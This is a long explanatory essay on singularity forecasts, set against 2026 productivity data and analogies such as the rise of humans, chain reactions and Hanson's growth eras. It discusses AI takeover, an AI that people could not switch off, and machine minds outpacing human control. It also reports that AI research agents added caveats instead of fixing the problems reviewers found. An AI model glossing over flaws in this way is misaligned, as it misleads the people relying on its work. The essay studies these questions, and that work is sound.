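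Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic answers that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck, but think the sceptic should also ask how to make them faster. On this account, people can work on bottlenecks. The pace of change then depends partly on how hard they try, so past delays are a less certain guide to future ones than the electricity example suggests.

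The biggest change concerns recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in the 2025 guide that the original essay barely discussed it because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence. They argued that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system. They also thought that researchers were nowhere close to achieving recursive self-improvement, though they admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone did. In the 2026 restatement, measuring progress towards it is the first item on the research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and say they take the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and doubt that success on the first kind is enough.

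*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. They did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers.

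*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the experiment, reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of solving them. They stopped with more than half of one budget unspent.

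Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were judging AI-written work, and may have preferred their own approach to the questions. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge these limits, and also that their well-known opinions could have affected the research. One reader suggested that some of the failures, such as budgeting time poorly, came from the software that managed the agents rather than from the AI models. If so, those failures may be easier to fix.

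Kapoor and Narayanan have a further argument in case later agents succeed. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

They write that even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts AI can do might produce only a small speed-up overall. The overall gain depends heavily on what share of the total time those parts originally took.

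| Share of the work that AI does 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole process |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

By Amdahl's law, if half the work still depends on people, factories or experiments, AI can at most double the pace, however fast it gets. If AI could do 90% of the work almost instantly, research that used to take nine years would take about one, which most people would consider a large speedup. The law therefore supports neither side until someone measures how much of the work AI cannot do.

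### Whether ordinary life would show a singularity

If a technology takes decades to change how people live, ordinary life may be a poor guide to whether a singularity is under way, but some critics have relied on it. Nordmann, born in 1956, compared his life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw electric light, telephones, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power come into use, and in 1924 she was among the first people in her neighbourhood to own a car. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann had watched men walk on the moon, "with little to come of it", and thought he had mainly seen the development of computers, along with the contraceptive pill.

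As with Kurzweil's milestones, the result depends on which inventions a person selects. One of Nordmann's readers began with the same impression but changed his mind while compiling a long list of changes since about 1957, from heart pacemakers to container shipping. Child mortality is a better measure, but it also favours the past. In the United States, infant mortality fell from 22% in 1890 to less than 1%, so no later invention can reduce it by as much.

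The best reply to Nordmann is that inventions can take decades to change ordinary life. His grandmother got her car 45 years after engineers built the first workable internal combustion engine, and the light bulb was already available when she was born. If she had judged by ordinary life in 1900, she would have missed the revolution that transformed the rest of her life. Her experience shows how much inventions can change life once they have spread, but it is weak evidence of how fast people were inventing things at the time, and the same is true of Nordmann's.

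The economist Robert Gordon has used more data to argue that progress is slowing. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, Gordon (2012) asked audiences to choose between two options. Under option A, they could keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a laptop with access to Amazon, but nothing invented since. Under option B, they could have everything up to Facebook, Twitter and the iPad, but would have to carry water into the house and waste out of it, and walk to an outhouse at three in the morning in the rain. Audiences usually laughed because option A was so obviously better.

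Gordon shows why plumbing mattered so much by describing the average North Carolina housewife, who in 1885 walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. He argues that many such improvements could happen only once. Americans went from being 75% rural to 80% urban, for example, and from freezing and sweltering rooms to a steady 22°C. He sees the same pattern in the growth of output per hour.

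| Period | US growth in output per hour, per year | Gordon's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1891–1972 | 2.3% | Electricity, engines, plumbing and their offshoots |
| 1972–1996 | 1.4% | Those inventions had largely had their effect |
| 1996–2004 | 2.5% | The internet and online commerce |
| 2004–2012 | 1.3% | The effect of the internet had faded |

The writer Kevin Kelly answered Gordon in *The Post-Productive Economy*, published on The Technium. He had stayed with farming families in Yunnan, China, who lived in huge, finely carved houses and had mobile phones and social media accounts, but no toilets or running water. Kelly concluded that they had chosen option B. Gordon replied that phones are cheap and toilets are of little use without pipes and sewers. Basic mobile phones also existed in 2002, so people could keep them under option A.

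Kelly lost that exchange with Gordon, but he had a better argument. Gordon wrote that earlier industrial revolutions took about a hundred years to have their full effect, and Kelly thought the networking of computers had begun only about twenty years earlier. He predicted that students in 2095 would criticise Gordon for missing inventions that were already visible in early form, including "cheap AI".

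*Mr. Bad Example*, a 2012 blog post, gives the most relevant reply, which is that people with today's internet but no plumbing would quickly invent plumbing. Gordon's choice tests how much people would miss an invention, not how much it helps them make other things. Few people would give up their toilet for a better microscope, but the microscope did more for medicine. One weakness of this reply is that people who know how sewers work still have to build them, which took American cities from about 1870 to 1930.

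Gordon's evidence therefore counts against the claim that recent products have transformed daily life, and against Kurzweil's claim in 2001 that productivity was entering the explosive part of its curve. It counts much less against the possibility of a future intelligence that could invent things, because none existed in the years he studied. Ricochet's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise?) of American Growth* quotes Gordon's colleague Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, whose general lesson from the history of technology is that "the past is a poor guide to the future".

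### The figures for 2026

The evidence from 2026 looks very different depending on which stage it comes from.

| Measure | Latest figure | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems that one OpenAI model solved or made progress on | 372 of about 4,000 | Invention |
| People who use AI | More than a billion | Early adoption |
| US output per hour, third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% higher than a year before | Adaptation |
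| US economic growth, third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% annual rate | All spending, including the building of data centres |

The figure for output per hour comes from *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). It is at the low end of the range for the past two years and below Gordon's average for 1891 to 1972, though his average covers the whole economy and the official figure leaves out farms and government. Earlier in the year, *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) compared the situation with the 1980s, when the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

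Economists disagree about whether the gains have begun. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thought they had. He expects productivity to follow a J-shaped curve, in which companies first spend heavily on a new technology and reorganise around it, and benefit later. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, could not yet see AI in the economic data. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson expects productivity growth to average at least 1.8% a year in the 2020s, up from 1.1% in the 2010s, but Gordon doubts it.

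The 4.3% is how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace. Axios (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the figure's upward revision to consumer spending and AI-driven business investment. Building a data centre adds to economic output whether or not its computers ever make anyone more productive. Fast growth of this kind is therefore much better evidence of how much investors expect from AI than of what AI has already done for the rest of the economy.

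The mathematical results are extraordinary. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) describes two more results that OpenAI released that month, on what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. One is a new kind of algorithm for linear programming, the mathematics that companies use to plan routes, schedules and production. The number of arithmetic steps it takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The 372 problems in the table were reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026). According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model got most of its roughly 4,000 problems as a single prompt.

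Even the result most obviously connected to practice may not change the economy for now. Companies already have linear programming methods that are fast on almost all the problems they meet, so a better theoretical guarantee may not make delivery routes any cheaper.

### Three readings of the gap

On the normal-technology view, people should expect this gap. The proofs are part of the invention stage, while productivity gains come with adaptation, the last and slowest stage. Proofs can also be checked, so they fall on the side of Kapoor and colleagues' chasm where AI does best. But the results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that there are relatively few real-world intellectual tasks at which AI could far surpass people, as it does in chess. Research mathematics now looks like one of those tasks, and it is more important than chess.

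How people who hold the technology-series view read the figures depends on what they mean by a singularity. If they mean that inventions arrive faster than people can absorb them, a large gap between what AI can do and how much the economy uses it is a sign of one. If they mean that life and output change ever faster, as Kurzweil's law implies, 2.1% is lower than they would expect, and they have to argue either that the statistics miss most of the improvement or that the rapid change is still to come. Gordon's reply to the first argument is that the statistics have always missed much of the value of new inventions, including the car.

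On the intelligence-transition view, the test for the start of a singularity is whether machines can do the hardest intellectual work better than people, not whether productivity rises. The proofs are direct evidence that machines can do this in one field, but they do not show that machines can run a research programme or design their own successors. Chalmers noted that machines could excel at one ability without improving at the others that matter, and the failed AI papers are a small example of that. Someone who holds the intelligence-transition view would still worry more about the next such experiment than about the next productivity report.

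Economists distinguish inventions by how they affect growth. The light bulb raised output as it spread, and then its effect on growth ended. The dynamo's effect lasted longer because it kept improving and led to many other inventions. The microscope made research itself more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, while people who expect an intelligence transition think AI will do research itself as well as help people do it. Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for his low estimates of AI's effects, told Fortune (2026) in June that really large productivity gains would need "something close to AGI", though he doubted that AI was close to it.

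Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary enormously. *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the Stanford economist Nick Bloom, contrasts two of them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, projects growth of 10% to 20% a year, which would double the economy every four to seven years. Acemoglu estimates 0.5% of additional growth in total over a decade. Growth figures may not settle the argument soon, because Princeton's slides from the same talk, also titled *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), show one path on which AI feeds its own growth and another on which bottlenecks hold it back, and describe the two as difficult to tell apart "for many years".

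Other figures could separate the three views sooner. The table gives roughly what each would lead a person to expect.

| Future figure | Technology-series view | Intelligence-transition view | Normal-technology view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | Rises from decade to decade | Could stay ordinary for years, then jump | Stays within the range of past industrial revolutions |
| Time from a new drug's discovery to its general use | Shortens steadily | Shortens sharply once AI can plan and carry out most of the work | Shortens only as people reform trials and regulation |
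| AI's success at open-ended research | One more ability among many | Overtakes the best human researchers | Lags behind checkable tasks, or meets new bottlenecks |
| Major inventions outside computing | More in each decade | A surge after AI takes over their design | No sudden change |

The pace of AI research itself would matter most to the intelligence-transition view, and the evaluator METR has begun to measure it. Narayanan and Kapoor have also made two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not do much better than trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

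Economic data could test some of these views better than others. Several years of 10% growth in output per hour would refute the normal-technology view, because no past technology has had that effect on a leading economy. Several more years of 2% growth would count against Kurzweil's and Amodei's predictions, but would be weak evidence about whether a greater intelligence is coming, just as the factories of 1900 were weak evidence about the eventual effect of electricity.

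## The analogies and how far they hold

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity because they expect it to spread as earlier technologies did. People who expect a singularity compare it to the rise of humans among the animals, a black hole, a nuclear chain reaction, stories about repeated doubling, and the beginnings of farming and industry. These comparisons suggest very different speeds of change, and most have nothing to do with who would be in charge afterwards.

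### From animals to humans

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked what would happen a month or two after the singularity. He wrote that he could offer only analogies, and he named one, the rise of humankind.

Vinge's analogy is about how living things solve problems. Natural selection tests a new design by producing the animal and letting it live or die, so "the world acts as its own simulator". A person who wants to cross a river can imagine wading in, realise within seconds that the current is too strong, and look for a log instead, without having risked their life. Vinge thought that this lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. He expected computers to run the same kind of simulation much faster still, making the future as different from the human past as humans are from other animals.

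Mijic based his analogy on the results of human intelligence. In his post for the series by Anissimov and Mijic, he wrote that intelligence gave humans control of a four-billion-year-old biosphere within a few tens of thousands of years. He thought the right metaphor for the singularity was "the leap from wild animals to human societies", with present-day humans as the starting point. His comparison therefore concerns control as well as speed, because people would be in the position animals are in now. He exaggerated when he wrote that humans had caused the extinction of millions of species. Biologists have documented fewer than a thousand extinctions since 1500, though they have certainly missed many more.

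The comparison seems to support a sudden jump because human brains are not very different from those of other apes.

| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 0.09 kg | 6 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | 28 billion |
| Human | 1.4 kg | 86 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion |

A chimpanzee has about four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey, and a human has about three times as many as a chimpanzee. These figures are estimates by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, who calculated the chimpanzee's neuron count from its brain size instead of counting directly. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander treats both steps as a quadrupling. He writes that the first "was pretty boring", while the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. AI developers enlarge their models by much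 more than this. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as GPT-2. By analogy, most such enlargements might bring ordinary improvements, and then one might bring a change as large as the step from chimpanzee to human.

The number of neurons cannot be the whole explanation. An elephant has three times as many as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as those of present-day people, and they died out.

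The dates are harder still to fit to a story about brains alone.

| Event | Years ago |
|---|---|
| Ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separate | about 7 million |
| Earliest known *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 |
| Farming begins | about 12,000 |
| Industrial revolution begins | about 250 |

Alexander tries scaling these dates to the history of AI. Seven million years is 1.4% of the roughly 500 million years since animals became common in the fossil record. The field of AI was founded in the mid-1950s, and 1.4% of the time since then is about a year, which is how long AI would take to go from chimpanzee level to human level. He calls the comparison forced, and it also leaves out a long delay. Mijic dates the rapid rise of humans to 12,000 years ago, but *Homo sapiens* had existed for about 288,000 years by then, with brains of roughly the present size. If having such a brain were enough,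 people would have built cities much sooner.

### Brains and culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues instead, in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, that people dominate other species mainly because they learn from one another, and so build up tools and techniques that no individual could have invented. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate a fern called nardoo, which is harmful unless prepared properly. Burke and Wills ate it without following all the steps, and both died. Their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha. The explorers were presumably as intelligent as the Yandruwandha, but they lacked the knowledge the Yandruwandha had inherited.

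Experiments with apes also support Henrich. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantity and cause, but far better at social tasks such as copying a solution that someone had shown them. The human experimenters may have given the children an advantage. Even so, the results suggest that children start with a special talent for learning from others, and that much of the broader gap between human and chimpanzee abilities develops later.

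*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* describes culture as a second evolutionary search, with ideas in place of genes. People copy ideas, alter them and drop the ones that fail. The search took off once each idea spread to more than one new person on average, and it continued after the people who held the ideas had died.

A small improvement in how accurately people copied skills could have made those skills last much longer. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo cites work by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately learners pass on skills. If each learner has a probability p of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − p) learners. At 90% accuracy that is 10 learners, at 95% it is 20, and at 99% it is 100. The longer a skill lasts, the more time people have to improve it. But a commenter pointed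 out that catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house. Better copying might therefore add skills one at a time, with no sudden jump in how many a group has.

The late start of farming is also ambiguous evidence for culture, because a warmer and steadier climate may explain the date. Farming began soon after the last ice age ended, and people in several parts of the world took it up independently within a few thousand years. Neither explanation involves a change in the brain. Humans were also unusually powerful before farming. They had reached Australia by around 50,000 years ago and probably helped to wipe out many of its large animals.

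Someone who thinks intelligence was decisive can reply that it made this kind of culture possible. Some groups of chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, and the young learn by watching their elders, but the technique hardly improves from one generation to the next. Human children can learn a language and then use it to learn almost anything else. On this view, asking whether brains or culture gave humans control is like asking whether a field's length or its width produces its area. The long delay is evidence that a better brain does not bring control quickly, but the control humans eventually gained could still have depended on one.

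The implications for AI depend on whether machines face the same bottleneck. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher quoted in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that they do not. Each human brain starts learning almost from scratch, and genes preserve almost none of what it learns before it dies. Once culture let people pass their learning on, a sudden jump was bound to follow. Developers do not train AI this way. Language models learned from a vast amount of human writing from the start, so Pope sees no reason for the jump to happen again.

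The same explanation is also a reason to expect a great deal from machines. A computer can copy a file perfectly, so an AI system could in principle pass whatever it learned to all its copies. By the formula above, the chain would never end. If accumulated learning made humans dominant, AI systems might be better at accumulating it than people are. The new leading intelligence would then look more like a society of machines than a single brilliant one, which fits Mijic's phrase about human societies better than it fits the picture of one machine taking over in a week.

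### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepts that humans pulled away from chimpanzees quickly but doubts that AI will repeat this. Ngo and Alexander both quote his argument at length. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on inventing technology, doing science or building up culture.
2. Evolution therefore did not select for these abilities and left easy improvements to them unmade.
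3. Once the abilities began to help individuals survive, evolution made the improvements quickly.
4. AI developers want useful systems all along, so they will not leave easy improvements unmade for long.
5. AI's usefulness should therefore rise more smoothly than human abilities did.

Evolution also acts mainly on individuals. Passing on knowledge greatly helps a group, but the teacher may gain very little. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs ever better products for years without a sales department. When the chief executive sets one up, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. This leap was possible only because the company had overlooked something obvious, and a company that cared about profit would have set up the department sooner.

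Christiano still expects enormous change. The world economy now takes about 25 years to double, and he predicts that it will double within four years before it first doubles within one. The four-year doubling would give people some warning of what was coming next.

Ngo mainly doubted whether developers would keep finding the easy improvements. AI researchers largely neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple ones. Ngo also suspected that nobody who had seen only chimpanzees would have predicted how valuable cultural learning could be. He gave a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI, and stressed that such numbers were very rough. Overall, he found Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing.

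Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied in the comments that Christiano's argument does not require developers to be cleverer than evolution. The point, Shah wrote, is "that evolution wasn't trying, not that it was dumb." Shah imagines a student who wants to become a great physicist and studies abstract algebra only when research requires it. After so much practice with physics, the student learns the algebra much faster than a typical beginner. Anyone who tested only the student's algebra would see a sudden jump, but the student's physics would show no such jump.

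That reply works best for abilities that developers can measure. They can tell whether a program runs or a proof is correct, and can train a model to do better. Judgement in open-ended research, where Kapoor and colleagues found AI weak, is much harder to score. Such judgement may develop mainly as a by-product of training for something else, as the ability to do science did in humans. It could then improve suddenly after years of disappointing results, or fail to develop.

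Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the same history. Human brains evolved for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, yet people later used much the same brains to build nuclear power plants. He concludes that a small change to a mind can sometimes improve its performance in many fields at once. AI developers might come across such a change too, although he grants that their path may differ because they are aiming for general ability. Alexander thought Christiano had shown that the comparison deserves little weight. He also noticed that Yudkowsky keeps returning to this analogy despite recommending that people reason about how AI works instead of using analogies.

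Their dispute is almost entirely about speed. If human abilities had risen smoothly over the seven million years, chimpanzees would still depend on what people decide to do with their forests. A gradual overtaking changes who leads just as a sudden one does, but it gives those being overtaken longer to respond.

### The event horizon

An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole. Nothing inside it can escape, including light. In the analogy, the inside is the world after the singularity, and a distant observer is a present-day person trying to see it. The conclusion is that people today cannot know what that world will be like.

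Kurzweil uses the event horizon analogy but rejects the conclusion that people can't know what lies beyond it. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed with Kevin Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and never becomes infinite, and explained that he meant an event horizon, not a point of infinity. Seeing past it is difficult, he wrote, but people can still use their intelligence "to infer what life is like inside". Physicists similarly use theory to calculate what happens inside a black hole that they cannot observe. *The Six Epochs* also says that the approaching singularity is already changing people's lives, much as a black hole disturbs matter before it reaches the horizon.

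He was slightly wrong to attribute the horizon to the high density of matter there, because matter at the horizon need not be dense. A black hole as heavy as a billion suns has a lower average density than water. Someone falling through its horizon would notice nothing special at that moment. History may be similar, since people living through great changes still find out what happens next one day at a time.

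The comparison fails more seriously because a black hole's horizon blocks every outside observer equally, however clever they are, whereas a better forecaster can see further into the future than a worse one. People can also predict an outcome without knowing the details. A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, but can predict who will win. Similarly, it might be impossible to foresee what a superintelligence would invent but quite easy to foresee that it would be in control. The event horizon does not help us judge whether it would be in control or how fast change would come, and it would describe the future after a nuclear war just as well.

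### Chain reactions

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Physicists use k for the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The same threshold determines whether ideas die out or spread, and *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* places the start of cultural evolution at that threshold.

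In the analogy with a nuclear chain reaction, each atom that splits stands for an improvement to an AI system, and the neutrons it releases stand for the extra ability that makes further improvements possible. Yudkowsky uses the nuclear bomb to argue that an AI slightly past the threshold could behave completely differently from one slightly short of it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view that the world had no "slightly worse nuke" as a warning.

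However, passing the threshold does not determine how fast the reaction grows. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first artificial nuclear reactor. It passed the same threshold as a bomb, but its reaction grew slowly enough to control.

| | Fermi's reactor | Atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Further splits per split (k) | 1.0006 | about 2 |
| Average time between generations | about 0.1 seconds | about 10 billionths of a second |
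| Time for the reaction to double | about 2 minutes | about 10 billionths of a second |

With k so close to 1, the reaction took about 1,155 generations to double. A few neutrons emerged seconds late, which made the average generation long enough for the team to control the reaction by moving rods in and out. A self-improving AI could resemble either case. Its rate of improvement would depend on how much each improvement helps with the next and how long a generation takes, including any time needed to build chips and train new systems.

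Researchers tend to find the easy improvements early, so k could fall as AI gets better. The comparison with a chain reaction also leaves this out, because the last uranium nucleus is as easy to split as the first. Even chain reactions can end early, as in the Hiroshima bomb, where less than 2% of the uranium split before the explosion blew the rest apart.

A nuclear reaction has no goals, so it cannot take charge of anything or try to stop someone from ending it. The bomb gave the people who built it power over others. Anyone who fears that an AI will take control needs a separate argument about what the AI would want and be able to do.

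### The chessboard and the lily pads

Kurzweil likes to tell the story of the inventor of chess, who asked the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The emperor thought this was a modest reward. After 32 squares he owed about four billion grains, which Kurzweil calls one large field's worth. After all 64 he owed 18 million trillion, which would require rice fields covering twice the surface of the Earth, including the oceans.

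In *The Six Epochs*, a lake's owner watches for lily pads, which double in number every few days. While they cover less than 1% of the water, he decides it is safe to go on holiday. Seven doublings later, there are 128 times as many pads, the lake is covered and his fish are dead.

The rice and the lily pads stand for technology, and the emperor and the owner stand for people who expect it to keep growing at its present pace. Kurzweil concludes that people will notice the change very late. His real example is the internet, whose growth few people noticed when it went from 20,000 to 80,000 connected computers in two years during the 1980s. Everybody noticed a decade later, when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same time.

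The stories explain this point well, but the doubling is part of the story, so they are no evidence that technology will keep doubling. In both stories, the doubling also runs into a limit. The inventor could never have collected his reward, since today's entire annual rice harvest would run out at around the 55th square. The lily pads have to stop spreading when they reach the edge of the lake.

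Nobody in either story becomes more intelligent. The owner could have cleared the lily pads in an afternoon if he had stayed at home. The chessboard story has two endings. In one, the emperor goes bankrupt, and in the other, he has the inventor beheaded. The rice doubles in the same way in both, so who wins depends on whether the emperor keeps his promise and not on the doubling.

Kurzweil mentions both endings but does not discuss how they differ. A few lines later he writes that progress "will literally get out of our control", and that people will lose the illusion that they can pull the plug. That may be true, but it does not follow from repeated doubling. Losing control requires something that can keep people away from the plug, or at least a reason why they would not want to pull it.

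### The shifts to farming and industry

Hanson compares the singularity with two earlier changes in the economy, the beginning of farming and the industrial revolution. Unlike the stories about doubling, his comparison uses historical data. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years and finds that the economy grew at a fairly steady rate for a long time, then switched to a much faster one, and later did so again. Hanson presented the idea to a wider audience in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008).

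| Era | Doubling time in the paper | Doubling time in the article | Doublings by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years | 10 |
| Possible next era | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | a week to a month | |

The article puts each speed-up at between 60-fold and 250-fold. If the next one were similar, a 15-year doubling time would fall to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's "a week to a month" better fits the paper's doubling time of 6.3 years. But that is the doubling time industry eventually reaches in his model, and it requires growth of nearly 12% a year. World output has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades. If it takes 25 years to double, the same speed-up would cut that to between five weeks and five months. Even at the slowest of these rates, the economy would grow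 more than fivefold in a year.

The timing is much less certain. If every era lasts about the same number of doublings, the next shift was overdue in 2008. If industry instead lasts 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did before humans appeared, the shift comes by about 2075. Each past shift took less time than the economy had previously needed to double, so the next might take less than 15 years from start to finish.

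Hanson tested his method by using only the data up to 1900 to forecast the twentieth century. A simple version of the model predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold, because it put the full arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that such models are better at predicting growth rates than dates. The prehistoric figures are also rough. They are based on population estimates and the assumption that most people lived near subsistence, and only a couple cover the time before 10,000 BC. Two shifts are too few to establish a pattern, and Hanson says it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue.

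His comparison does not fit well with the view of the singularity as a run of new technologies. He found little sign that growth had accelerated between 1950 and 2003, despite all the inventions of those years. Fire, writing, plastics and computers each mattered a great deal, but none changed the basic growth rate. He thinks the next shift needs something that affects almost the whole economy. He considers a machine that can replace human labour the most likely candidate, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

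The machines would not have to be more intelligent than people. Hanson expects them to be emulated human brains, which companies could copy in far less time than it takes to raise and educate a worker. If ordinary minds became cheap enough to copy by the billion, growth could speed up as much as it did in the past. This would be a singularity without a greater intelligence, unless billions of fast copies working together count as one.

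It would still change who is in charge. Hanson expects people to own land and machine companies and to live well on a small share of a fast-growing economy, while fast machine minds hold key positions of authority and outpace slow human committees. People who owned nothing might be unable to live on their wages. The shift to farming is a warning that a group can lose its leading position to others who are merely more numerous and productive. Farmers were no more intelligent than hunter-gatherers, but their numbers grew so much faster that they soon made up most of humanity.

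### Whether minds have a single scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly rejects an assumption behind the comparison with animals, that minds stand on a ladder with room for another rung above humans. He argues that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Zoologists have no single measure for ranking the intelligence of an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could match. Kelly adds that evolution has no ladder either, because all living species have survived for the same length of time.

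He expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others. He compares this to the Cambrian explosion, the period more than 500 million years ago when many new kinds of animal appeared, rather than to a nuclear explosion. He points out that machines as a group can outdo people at every physical feat, but no single machine can do everything an average person can.

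Kelly is right that nobody has a scale for ranking all minds, but some abilities, such as planning, cooperation and making tools, matter far more for control than others do. People decide what happens to the forest without needing a better memory for buried acorns than squirrels have. Tractors replaced horses on farms even though they cannot jump fences or reproduce. A machine could likewise be worse than people at many things and still come to make the important decisions.

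He also argues that a mind that does everything must do each thing less well than a specialist, because engineers always have to make trade-offs. That seemed more convincing when he wrote it in 2017. General-purpose language models have since overtaken many single-task programs, including some for translation.

Kevin Kelly's strongest objection is to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that a lack of intelligence is the only thing holding back progress. No mind could work out how cells age just by reading everything scientists have published, because some of the necessary facts have not been discovered. Someone has to do the experiments, and living cells take time to grow. This is also a problem for Vinge's comparison. A person can test a river crossing in their head only because they already know how water behaves. Faster simulation helps most where people understand the rules well, as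 in mathematics or chess, and least where they are still trying to discover them.

### The comparisons side by side

Alexander calls debates like these "reference class tennis", because each side answers one comparison with another. One side says AI will develop slowly because the industrial revolution was slow, and the other says it will develop fast because the first atomic bomb was sudden. He jokes that a computer has a hard case like a turtle, so AI should be slow, but is dangerous like a tiger, so it should be fast. The joke works because a resemblance is evidence only if it involves whatever caused the speed in the original case. Hanson's comparison at least rests on a proposed cause, a new source of labour, and the comparison with animals rests on another, a new way of solving problems. These are also the believers' only comparisons in which one group displaces another.

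| Analogy | Expected speed | Who ends up in charge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals to humans | Much faster than before, though the original took thousands of years or more | The more capable newcomers | It is a single case, and culture did much of the work |
| Event horizon | None in particular | No answer | People can reason about what they cannot see |
| Chain reaction | Slow or extremely fast once past a threshold | No answer | Improvements may get harder to find |
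| Chessboard and lily pads | Steady doubling that people notice late | No answer | The stories assume that the doubling continues |
| Farming and industry | The economy doubles in weeks or months | Owners, and the fast minds that manage for them | There are only two past shifts, with poor early data |
| Cambrian explosion | None in particular | No single kind of mind | A mind can dominate without being better at everything |

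## Whether AI research speeds itself up

Analogies can't show how much one improvement to AI helps researchers make the next, and people who hold the two conceptions of the singularity expect different answers. Kurzweil's curve for computing kept rising while engineers replaced one method after another. If invention follows such a curve no matter who does the inventing, an AI that does research is one more invention on the curve, like the transistor. Good's argument, however, assumes that the inventor's ability matters. If it does, the curve may have been smooth only because human brains stayed the same, and a better inventor would change its shape.

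### A model of returns to research

In the simplest model, AI does all the research, and research gets harder, so each doubling of AI capability takes m times as much effort as the one before. Doubling AI's capability also doubles the research it does in a month, so each doubling takes m/2 times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling | Months if m = 1.5 | Months if m = 2 | Months if m = 2.5 |
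|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 3rd | 7 | 12 | 19 |
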